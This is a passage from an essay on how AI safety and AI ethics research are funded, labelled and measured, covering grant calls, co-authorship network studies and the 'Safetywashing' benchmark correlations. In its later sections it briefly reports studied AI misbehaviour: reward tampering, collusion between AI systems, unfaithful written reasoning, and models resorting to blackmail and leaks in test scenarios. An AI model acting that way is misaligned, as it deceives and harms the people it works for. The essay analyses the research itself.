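
Open Philanthropy listed its $5 million under potential risks from advanced AI, but the call's programme description mentions neither superintelligence nor extinction, and a control engineer could apply without knowing about either. The call does express some of that concern in other words. It lists "competently achieving unintended objectives" among the failures that developers must prevent, which is very close to what Christiano would call misalignment. It also invites research on the internal logic of trained models, to find behaviour that ordinary tests would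 miss.

### What reviewers chose

The next table pairs phrases from the calls with awards that fit them. The fairness awards come from Amazon Science's list of 2022 winners, and the safety awards come from the NSF's 2023 announcement.

| Programme | Wording of the call | Award | What the researchers proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | "differences in training and test data" between groups | Texas at Dallas | Keep predictions fair when patterns shift, as loan risks did in the pandemic |
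| Fairness | "transparency, explainability" | Bowling Green State | Explain the risk scores that juvenile courts use, and check them for bias |
| Fairness | "normative and other concepts of fairness" | Harvard | Ask whether standard fairness measures harm the groups they should protect |
| Safety | "robust to extreme events" | Virginia Tech and Berkeley | Stress-test systems that help run power grids |
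| Safety | "monitoring them for anomalous and unsafe behavior" | Princeton | Watch over robots and self-driving cars, and intervene when necessary |
| Safety | "competently achieving unintended objectives" | Harvard | Keep generative AI from straying from its intended behaviour |

The Dallas and Virginia Tech projects face the same technical difficulty, which is that a model trained under one set of conditions has to work under another. The harm is an unfair decision about a person in the Dallas project and a power supply failure in the Virginia Tech project. Researchers on the two projects could reasonably share methods, but they would need different people to tell them what counts as a bad outcome.

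Safety grants could also cover bias. A team from UCLA and the University of Illinois used one for a project that promised methods for checking AI-generated sequences to prevent discrimination, "align AI systems with human values" and build public trust. Preventing discrimination was an aim of the other programme, but the reviewers evidently did not object.

Most of the safety money, however, seems to have gone to research on machines that move or control something. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop Rajeev Alur organised for the programme's investigators, finds that most of them came from control theory, the engineering of computer-controlled machines, or formal methods, which use mathematics to prove how a program behaves. Augusta University's *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems* describes a project on preventing collisions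 with vehicles and pedestrians. In 2024 nearly $1.5 million went to the University of New Hampshire's *Learning Safe Policy from Human Demonstrations to Support Robot-Assisted Aging-in-Place*, on robots that help older people stay in their homes.

A project that Alur led shows what the call's idea of safety meant in practice. As University of Pennsylvania's *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants* describes it, the team wanted to train a robot to cook pasta and set a table:

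1. The researchers write a logical specification of the task and give the robot visual examples, so that it can recognise water boiling or water spilling.
2. They develop ways for it to estimate how uncertain it is.
3. The robot checks its own work as it goes.
4. They look for situations in which it will fail, and create them on purpose.
5. They test the whole system in simulation and then in a mock kitchen.

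This is much closer to the office-cleaning robot of "Concrete Problems" than to an AI that deceives its developers. It also suits a programme that demanded precise claims, because people can define a spill fairly exactly. A claim about a machine cleverer than its designers would be much harder to specify, and nobody could have tested it on a real one.

Neither call left much room for asking whether anyone should build a system at all. The Bowling Green team would test whether people understand a juvenile risk score and whether it works as well for girls as for boys. Better explanations won't help if courts shouldn't score children. The call did not forbid that conclusion, but it required "computational innovation", which fits poorly with it.

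### A researcher who apparently won under both names

Hanghang Tong, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, studies networks, such as bank accounts linked by payments. Holloway reports in *Tong wins NSF-Amazon award to improve AI fairness* that a team led by Tong won more than $1 million over three years from the fairness programme. The project is listed as Arizona State University's *Towards a Computational Foundation for Fair Network Learning*.

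In 2024 Tong and Jingrui He won $800,000 for "NetSafe: Towards a Computational Foundation of Safe Graph Neural Networks". Adams (2024), in *Illinois team receives NSF grant for safe graph neural networks*, attributes the grant to an "NSF AI-Safety program". This was very probably Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, because $800,000 was the programme's limit for smaller projects and Tong attended its 2025 workshop.

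The titles of Tong's two projects are nearly the same apart from "fair" and "safe", but the descriptions differ more. An abstract on Grantome, a database of research grants, matches the fairness project and describes research on how to make the results of network learning "explainable, transparent, and fair". The safety project is about errors in the training data and conditions that change after training. For example, a bank might train its fraud detector on wrongly labelled transactions, or a new type of fraud might appear after training.

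So the label changed along with the questions, while the investigator and the kind of data stayed the same. The fraud example also shows how the wording of a call can affect how research is described. Tong told Adams that fraudsters may change their behaviour to get past a detector, and classed this as a "dataset shift". Someone in computer security would call those fraudsters adversaries, and research on defending against adversaries was out of scope. "Dataset shift" is an ordinary term in machine learning, and there is no sign that Tong chose it for that reason.

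Tong's career alone can't show how the programmes affected other researchers' careers. Many researchers were working on the robustness of such networks in these years, and Tong might have turned to it without the grant.

### Why the totals are hard to compare

The totals in the table of six programmes can't be used to compare funding for safety with funding for research on ethics, fairness and responsibility. The second total is about 20 times the first, but most of it is the $500 million for Humanity AI, a five-year pledge that also covers schools and the arts. The table also omits Open Philanthropy's direct grants for AI safety, which come to hundreds of millions of dollars.

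The better figures are for single commitments. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy expected to spend about $40 million on one call for technical safety research. On the other side, Humanity AI would spend an average of $100 million a year if its foundations keep to their plan, and ten philanthropies announced $200 million in 2023. These sums cover different periods, and adding them risks counting money twice because some foundations took part in both of the last two pledges.

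Published totals for a single programme can differ. The 2015 competition was listed at $6 million in its call, about $7 million when the institute announced the winners, and $6.5 million on the institute's current website. The $11 million in the headline was roughly what Musk and Open Philanthropy had given, much of it for later grants. The 2022 fairness awards were described as "up to $9.5 million", but the amounts that Amazon Science lists for the 13 projects add up to about $6.3 million. NSF's *Notice for Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon* warns that NSF's award records leave out Amazon's share, which probably explains the difference.

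Better bookkeeping would fix those discrepancies, but people would still disagree about what to count. The NSF's two programmes had about $40 million between them. Only $5 million of this is safety funding if the term is limited to money that a donor gave because of risks from advanced AI. Going by the programmes' names, the figure is $20 million. Under Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition, which includes any project meant to reduce harm from AI, it is close to the full $40 million. Anyone who calculates a total for "AI safety" must therefore first take a side in the dispute that people want to use the total to settle.

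Companies' own spending is the largest gap in the funding record because they disclose very little of it. The figures they do give may be only promises, like the computing power OpenAI offered its Superalignment team. Company spending is also harder to classify, since training like InstructGPT's was both alignment research and product work. If all such training counted as safety spending, AI companies would be by far the world's biggest safety funders, but excluding it entirely would leave out methods that safety researchers developed.

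### Whether funders set the agenda

Most of these agendas existed before the funding. In three cases, funders paid researchers for work they already wanted to do. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark's list of research priorities, which accompanied the 2015 call, came out of a conference held before Musk announced his donation. Computer scientists had been holding workshops on fairness since 2014, five years before NSF issued its first call with Amazon. The University of Pennsylvania team behind the kitchen robot already worked together at a centre for trustworthy AI.

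People who wrote an agenda sometimes went on to fund it. Daniel Dewey co-wrote the 2015 priorities and helped the Future of Life Institute run its competition. Open Philanthropy then made him its programme officer for risks from advanced AI. It is hard to tell from his career whether the donor was steering researchers or the other way round.

Funders still choose which existing agendas will grow, and applicants notice what funders want. In one award abstract on CPS-VO, a website for researchers who work on computer-controlled physical systems, the researchers promise "sound design principles that practitioners could leverage to achieve safety specifications". The NSF had used almost exactly these words in its call to describe the outcome it wanted. The abstract repeats other phrases from the call, including the ones about extreme events and unsafe behaviour. This is good evidence that the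 call influenced how people described their research. It doesn't show whether they also did different research, because anyone who writes grant applications learns to use the funder's vocabulary.

Critics worry most about funders that sell the technology under study. Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla compared technology companies' support for universities with the tobacco industry's support for research on smoking. In 2021 they reported that, at four leading universities, more than half of the computer science professors whose funding they could trace had taken money from large technology companies, and that the proportion was similar among those who worked on AI ethics. These figures don't establish that the money altered anyone's findings. Similarly, the dispute over FAccT's sponsors never established that sponsorship changed which papers the conference accepted.

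The NSF gave Amazon, its partner in the fairness programme, less access than it gave Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, its partners in the safety programme. Amazon could not take part in reviewing, observe it or see the proposals. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures could observe the reviews of safety proposals and read the anonymous comments, although the NSF made the decisions in both programmes.

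A sponsor excluded from reviews still has influence, because much of the selection happens when someone decides to have a programme on fairness and sets its purpose. Amazon's spokesman for the 2022 awards was a vice president of Alexa, its voice assistant, and one award was for speech recognition that works for people with regional accents or disabilities. That research is useful, including to a company that sells voice assistants. But the same list includes a Columbia project on discrimination in online advertising and pricing, which are also Amazon's business, and a company that controlled the list might have preferred to leave that project out.

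Researchers also press funders to adopt their agendas. *Science of Safe AI* argues that companies give safety a low priority because it is hard to make money from, which makes it a "particularly worthwhile focus" for government-funded academics. This argument answers in advance the objection Gladstone had made to Tyndall's generation, that industrialists could pay for useful research. The workshop's participants could not agree on one definition of safety but still recommended a research programme in its name. They also wanted to include attacks and defences, which the original call had excluded, so people the programme had funded were already trying to widen it.

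Comparing applicants who barely won a grant with those who barely missed one would test a funder's influence much better. If those who missed out did the same research with other money, the programme had mostly relabelled work that would have happened anyway. The NSF has the reviewers' ratings that such a study would need, but it keeps reviews confidential.

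## What the publication record shows about labels and research agendas

Grant reviews are confidential, but published papers and their author lists are public. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used this record to map who works with whom in AI safety and AI ethics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used it to check whether papers in each field discuss the other field. Both studies found a wide gap between the fields. Its size depends a good deal on how the researchers sorted the papers, and neither study can show whether the labels caused it.

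### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers that twelve conferences published between 2020 and 2025. Nine of the conferences cover machine learning, AI in general or language technology. The others are AIES, FAccT and a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. The sample leaves out preprints, where safety researchers publish much of their work. Roytburg and Miller then sorted the papers in four steps:

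1. They searched for 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias".
2. Keywords alone let in many irrelevant papers, so a language model read each title and abstract and discarded papers that were not mainly about either field. This left 6,442.
3. They divided the number of safety keywords in each paper by the number of keywords from both lists. A score of 1 meant pure safety (2,874 papers), 0 meant pure ethics (2,959), and anything in between meant mixed (609).
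4. They scored authors in the same way across all their papers, and kept the 4,564 who had written at least two.

In the network of these authors, 83.1 percent of the links joined two people in the same field and 16.9 percent crossed between fields. Among authors who matched only one list of keywords, 1,233 were in safety and 1,003 in ethics, or about 55 and 45 percent. If people chose co-authors at random in those proportions, the share of pairs that crossed between fields would be 2 × 0.55 × 0.45, where the 2 is needed because either member of the pair could be the safety researcher. That comes to 49.5 percent, about three times the observed share.

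When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the field labels among the authors, the shuffled networks were much less divided than the real one, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the division. The 2,328 mixed authors, who make up 51 percent of the network, are a harder problem. By the definitions above, a pure safety author and a pure ethics author can never have written a paper together, because its keywords would count towards both of them and make at least one of them mixed. The links between the fields must therefore involve mixed authors, whom Roytburg and Miller presumably assigned to whichever field supplied more of their keywords. The 83.1 percent thus depends on how they divided up people who used the vocabulary of both fields.

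The keywords also classify some research in debatable ways. "Explainability" is on the safety list, so a paper about explaining loan refusals to customers could count as pure safety if it used no word from the ethics list.

Roytburg and Miller's abstract adds that 5 percent of papers carry more than 85 percent of the connections between the fields, a claim they kept when the IASEAI proceedings published the study in July 2026. But the detailed results are about authors, not papers. The best-connected 5 percent of authors lie on 88.1 percent of the shortest co-author chains that link a safety researcher to an ethics researcher. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the field labels, the figure was still 86.4 percent, so nearly all of this concentration comes from a few people who write with very many others, regardless of anyone's field.

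The two fields are also closer to each other than one might infer from the 83.1 percent figure. Among pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, 16.9 percent are connected within five steps of co-authorship (the match with the earlier figure is a coincidence), compared with 21.5 percent in the shuffled networks. Among pairs of ethics researchers, only 15.0 percent are connected this closely, so an ethics researcher is slightly more likely to be within five steps of a random safety researcher than of another random ethics researcher.

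### Whether papers discuss the other field

Two people can ignore each other's work while sharing a co-author, or discuss it closely without ever meeting. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh therefore looked at what papers say. Their revised study of October 2026 covers 3,555 papers, five more than the first version, and places each one on two scales from 1 to 4. *Engagement* is how directly a paper addresses the other field's positions and priorities. *Integration* is how far it brings the two fields' concerns together. Combining the scales gives four modes:

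| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,392 |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High | 72 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 |

A polemic against the other field counts as confrontational. A paper that treats one problem as a concern of both fields, without discussing their disagreements, counts as coexistence. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh prefer bridging, in which researchers address the disagreements and look for problems they can work on together. Disengaged papers made up 95.4 percent of the total.

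The fields differ most in how often they confront each other. Among papers that were not disengaged, 26 of the 71 ethics papers were confrontational, compared with only 6 of the 92 safety papers. The other safety papers were coexisting (48) or bridging (38). This agrees with the public dispute of 2023, in which ethics researchers objected to talk of extinction more often than safety researchers objected to work on bias. The difference may also reflect where people publish. FAccT and AIES accept critical essays, whereas safety researchers can post complaints about AI ethics on LessWrong, which the sample leaves out.

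Confrontational and bridging papers argue about much the same subjects. About 44 percent of each group discuss how to anticipate catastrophe and whether others have framed it properly, compared with 21 percent of coexisting papers. Even so, of the 1,254 positions on particular risks and remedies that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh coded in these papers, only 1.4 percent contested the risk or remedy.

The scoring rules make it easy for a paper to count as disengaged, so the 95.4 percent figure is weaker evidence of mutual neglect than it seems. Sharing a topic does not count as engagement, so a safety paper that covers privacy gets the lowest engagement score unless it also discusses AI ethics as a field. A technical paper that combines a fairness measure with a robustness method gets 2 out of 4 for integration if it treats them only as technical ingredients. The Texas at Dallas project on keeping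 predictions fair when patterns shift would probably count as disengaged, although both fields study that problem.

The sample has a similar effect. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh supplemented the safety papers in their earlier review with work from 35 organisations, including Google Research and Meta, which publish a lot of ordinary machine learning research. The safety sample includes *Consistency Models*, in which OpenAI researchers introduced a faster way to generate images. There is no reason to expect that paper to discuss AI ethics or AI safety.

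A language model assigned the scores, and people checked it on 272 papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh report the agreement as Cohen's kappa, κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ), where pₒ is how often the raters agreed and pₑ is how often they would have agreed by chance. Correcting for chance matters when one answer is common. Two raters who each called 95 percent of papers disengaged at random would agree on about 90 percent of them. The final values were 0.68 for engagement and 0.62 for integration, which most researchers would accept. But agreement rose to these levels only after the people had read the model's reasons for its scores, so the values partly measure how much those reasons persuaded them.

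Small errors also matter more for the rare modes. If the model wrongly put 1 percent of the disengaged papers in those modes, that would be 34 papers, more than the whole confrontational group. Such errors wouldn't change the finding that most papers don't discuss the other field, but they might change the comparisons among the three small groups.

### Separate topics and shared ones

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also compared the papers' topics. One of them assigned the topics from titles and abstracts, and nobody independently checked the results.

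Some risks appeared almost entirely in one field. Only ethics papers dealt much with environmental inequity, algorithmic management of workers, data collection without consent, or automated decisions that people can't challenge. Only safety papers dealt much with agents that tamper with their own rewards, AI systems that improve themselves, collusion between AI systems, or language models whose written reasoning doesn't reflect how they reached an answer.

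Other subjects appeared in both fields, but researchers asked different questions about them.

| Shared subject | Usual question in ethics papers | Usual question in safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining AI systems | Can the people affected use the explanation? | What happens inside the model, and can we monitor or control it? |
| Benchmarks | Do they measure fair outcomes? | Do they measure robustness, misuse and dangerous abilities? |
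| Governance | Who is liable when something goes wrong? | Does the system stay reliable throughout its life? |
| Training data | Where did it come from, and who owns it? | What does the model memorise, and what can it generalise? |
| Changing conditions | Do predictions stay fair? | Does performance hold up? |

The two fields overlap mainly on value alignment. Papers in the three small groups tend to discuss which values AI systems should serve and how to govern those systems, and they mostly leave out engineering subjects such as resistance to attack. Ethics researchers can ask whose values a system should follow without accepting any forecast of superintelligence, which may be why the subject attracts both fields.

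Bias provides less common ground. The papers in the small groups mentioned discrimination as a risk more often than disengaged papers did, but were less likely to include work on methods for making systems fairer. These differences were consistent across the groups, but none was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

Separating the fields causes practical problems when one field's remedy interferes with the other's. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite a finding that methods for reducing toxic speech can bias a language model against marginalised groups, and a proof that it is harder to make learning both robust and private than to achieve either alone. A team that tests only for its own field's goal could miss damage to the other's.

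The language of the two fields has become more alike over time, mainly because safety papers have come to resemble the average ethics paper. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think this may be a sign that the fields are converging. They also warn that AI writing tools may be making all scientific prose more uniform.

### Separation without a quarrel

Specialists in most subjects work mainly with one another. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) maps AI research and finds clear boundaries between subfields in 2000–2009, followed by growing links between general AI research, computer vision and language technology. Those subfields had different data, methods and literature, and they separated and later drew closer without a public dispute over their names.

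The studies of safety and ethics don't include a comparison of this kind. Roytburg and Miller could have applied their method to computer vision and language technology, using papers from some of the same conferences. If about 17 percent of the links crossed between those subjects too, the gap between safety and ethics would not be unusual, but if 35 percent did, boundary-work might explain the difference.

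Separating a paper's vocabulary from its subject would also help. Roytburg and Miller used keywords to identify the field, so they could not test whether people in different fields use different words for the same harm. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a study of 69,290 papers from ten conferences, is better designed for this. It separates whether an abstract mentions harm to people from whether the abstract describes that harm in the language of safety or of ethics.

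### Safetywashing

Researchers can also test whether a label matches what a piece of work measures. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) did this for benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare AI models. It defined safetywashing as presenting improvements in a model's general capabilities as progress in safety. Most of the researchers worked at the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the statement on extinction, so the criticism came from inside the safety community.

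They first computed a single capabilities score for each of 26 chat models. They took the models' scores on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, put the tests on a common scale, and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. A model's capabilities score was its value on this combination, which accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the test scores.

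Next, Ren and colleagues ranked the models by capabilities score and by their results on a safety benchmark, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100 percent means the rankings are identical, and a negative one means more capable models tend to do worse on safety. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40 percent as low.

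| What the benchmark is supposed to measure | Benchmark | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Overseeing systems smarter than people | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Alignment with human preferences | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Bias in decisions about people | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Resistance to human-written jailbreaks | HarmBench | −31.4% |
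| Not simply agreeing with the user | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lack of knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks that Ren and colleagues studied correlated closely with general capabilities, so a developer could improve its results just by training a larger model and then announce progress in safety. The researchers connect this with the *jangle fallacy*, psychologists' term for the mistaken belief that two things must be different because they have different names. Most of the bias benchmarks, which ethics researchers might have claimed as their own, did not correlate closely with capabilities, while several alignment benchmarks did.

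The choice of formula can determine the result. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives with 70 percent confidence are right 70 percent of the time. One common measure, the Brier score, adds calibration error to a second term, c(1 − c), where c is how often the model is right. Suppose one model is always 60 percent confident and is right 60 percent of the time, and another is always 90 percent confident and is right 90 percent of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.09. The second model's score is better (lower) only because it is right more often. Across chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 95.5 percent with accuracy, whereas a measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of 20.1 percent.

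A safety property can still be important when the correlation is high. A self-driving car that recognises pedestrians more reliably is safer, even if its engineers only wanted better vision. The result is more useful for deciding where to direct effort, because a problem that shrinks as models grow needs less work from safety researchers than one that gets worse. The NSF had made a similar distinction in its call for safety research.

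Ren and colleagues went further and proposed limiting "AI safety" in machine learning to research goals that are measurably separable from capabilities. They called alignment theory "a counterproductive paradigm" for choosing such goals. This is monopolization in Gieryn's sense, since much of the research that OpenAI and others called alignment would no longer qualify as AI safety. The proposal was not simply self-serving, though, because two of the researchers, Steven Basart and Dan Hendrycks, had helped create ETHICS, which has one of the highest correlations in the table.

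They suggest three causes of safetywashing: people assume that anything a safety team publishes is about safety, companies want a good image, and researchers want grants. Their correlations are evidence that safetywashing is possible, but they did not measure how often any of these causes led to it. Their best example is BBQ Disambiguated. Its creators offered it as an ordinary question-answering test to compare with the real bias test, but Google DeepMind reported scores on it as a safety result.

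### What later studies of benchmarks found

Later studies mostly measured models' behaviour rather than their knowledge, and found weaker links with capability. *PropensityBench* (2025) tests whether models use dangerous abilities when they have the opportunity. It reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between safe behaviour and a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two answers. Ren and colleagues had listed Chatbot Arena among the common benchmarks for alignment little more than a year earlier, but *PropensityBench* used it as the measure of general capability.

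*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) covers ten leading models in ten languages. Attacks succeeded less often where a model did better on a general knowledge test (a correlation of −0.47), but the correlation fell to −0.03 after the researchers subtracted the average for each model and each language. A model that scored higher on the knowledge test in Spanish than in German was not noticeably harder to attack in Spanish. Ren and colleagues compared whole models without such a correction, so some of their correlations may also come from other differences between models, such as how much safety training each company does.

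*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 22 models on four benchmarks for AI agents. Models that scored higher on knowledge tests tended to complete more of the ordinary customer-service tasks (a correlation of +0.60) but to do worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44). The second correlation weakened to −0.16 when Wang and colleagues enlarged the group to 40 models. The correlation between knowledge and correctly recognising harmless behaviour fell from 0.85 with nine models to 0.16 with twenty. Ren and colleagues had only 26 chat models, so their weaker results could change as well.

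Wang and colleagues also found that a useless strategy, answering "unsafe" every time, does well on the R-Judge benchmark. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and judges whether each was unsafe. The main score, F1, rewards catching unsafe records and penalises false alarms. If a share π of the records is unsafe, this strategy scores 2π/(1 + π). In R-Judge π is 0.527, which gives 0.690, and five of 21 real models scored lower.

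Such tests have multiplied anyway. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) counts two in 2023 and 40 by early 2026. Twenty-four of the 40 report only safety, so an agent may look safe because it is too incompetent to do harm. Nobody has checked any of the results against records of real incidents. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks and recommends borrowing from established risk management and measurement theory, which is close to what Khlaaf and other safety engineers had asked for.

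Ren and colleagues cautiously distinguished tests of knowledge about ethics or truth, whose scores tend to correlate with capability, from tests of how a model acts, whose scores tend not to. These results are compatible with that distinction. The word "safety" covers both kinds of test, so a buyer who sees only a safety score can't tell which kind it came from.

### What would show that a label changed the research

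Labels and topics could be strongly associated for several reasons. Someone who wants to study reward hacking may call it safety because other people do, so the agenda determines the label. An employer or doctoral supervisor may supply both the agenda and the label. Or the label may come first and affect whom a researcher meets, which conference accepts their paper and what they work on next. All three would produce the separate clusters that Roytburg and Miller found. Published papers also omit the projects that people abandoned because the work didn't fit a label, and those projects may be the most important evidence.

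Following the same people over time could help show whether labels influence research. Roytburg and Miller's sample contains thousands of authors with at least two papers. If authors usually changed their vocabulary before their methods and co-authors, that would be weak evidence that the label caused the later changes, because people often describe the work they plan to do before they do it.

Label changes imposed from outside are more informative because the researchers did not choose them. Suppose a government removes "fairness" from the name of a programme, and papers on bias then fall from 20 to 8 percent of its researchers' output. Over the same period, they fall from 20 to 15 percent among similar researchers elsewhere. The estimated effect of the change is the 12-point fall minus the 5-point fall, or 7 points. This assumes that both groups would otherwise have changed by the same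 amount. The estimate also requires several years of papers, because research published just after a change was usually under way before it.

In practice, however, other changes usually accompany a change of name. The ministers who renamed Britain's AI Safety Institute also told it not to focus on bias, so a fall in its papers on bias could be due to that instruction rather than the new name.

An experiment could isolate the effect of the label. Researchers could write the pair of near-identical papers that Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagined, or one proposal with "safety" in some copies and "ethics" in others, and randomly assign the versions to conference reviewers or grant-makers. Any consistent difference in their ratings would come from the label. Researchers could repeat the experiment with doctoral students, asking which project they would join, to test whether labels also affect who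 enters a field.
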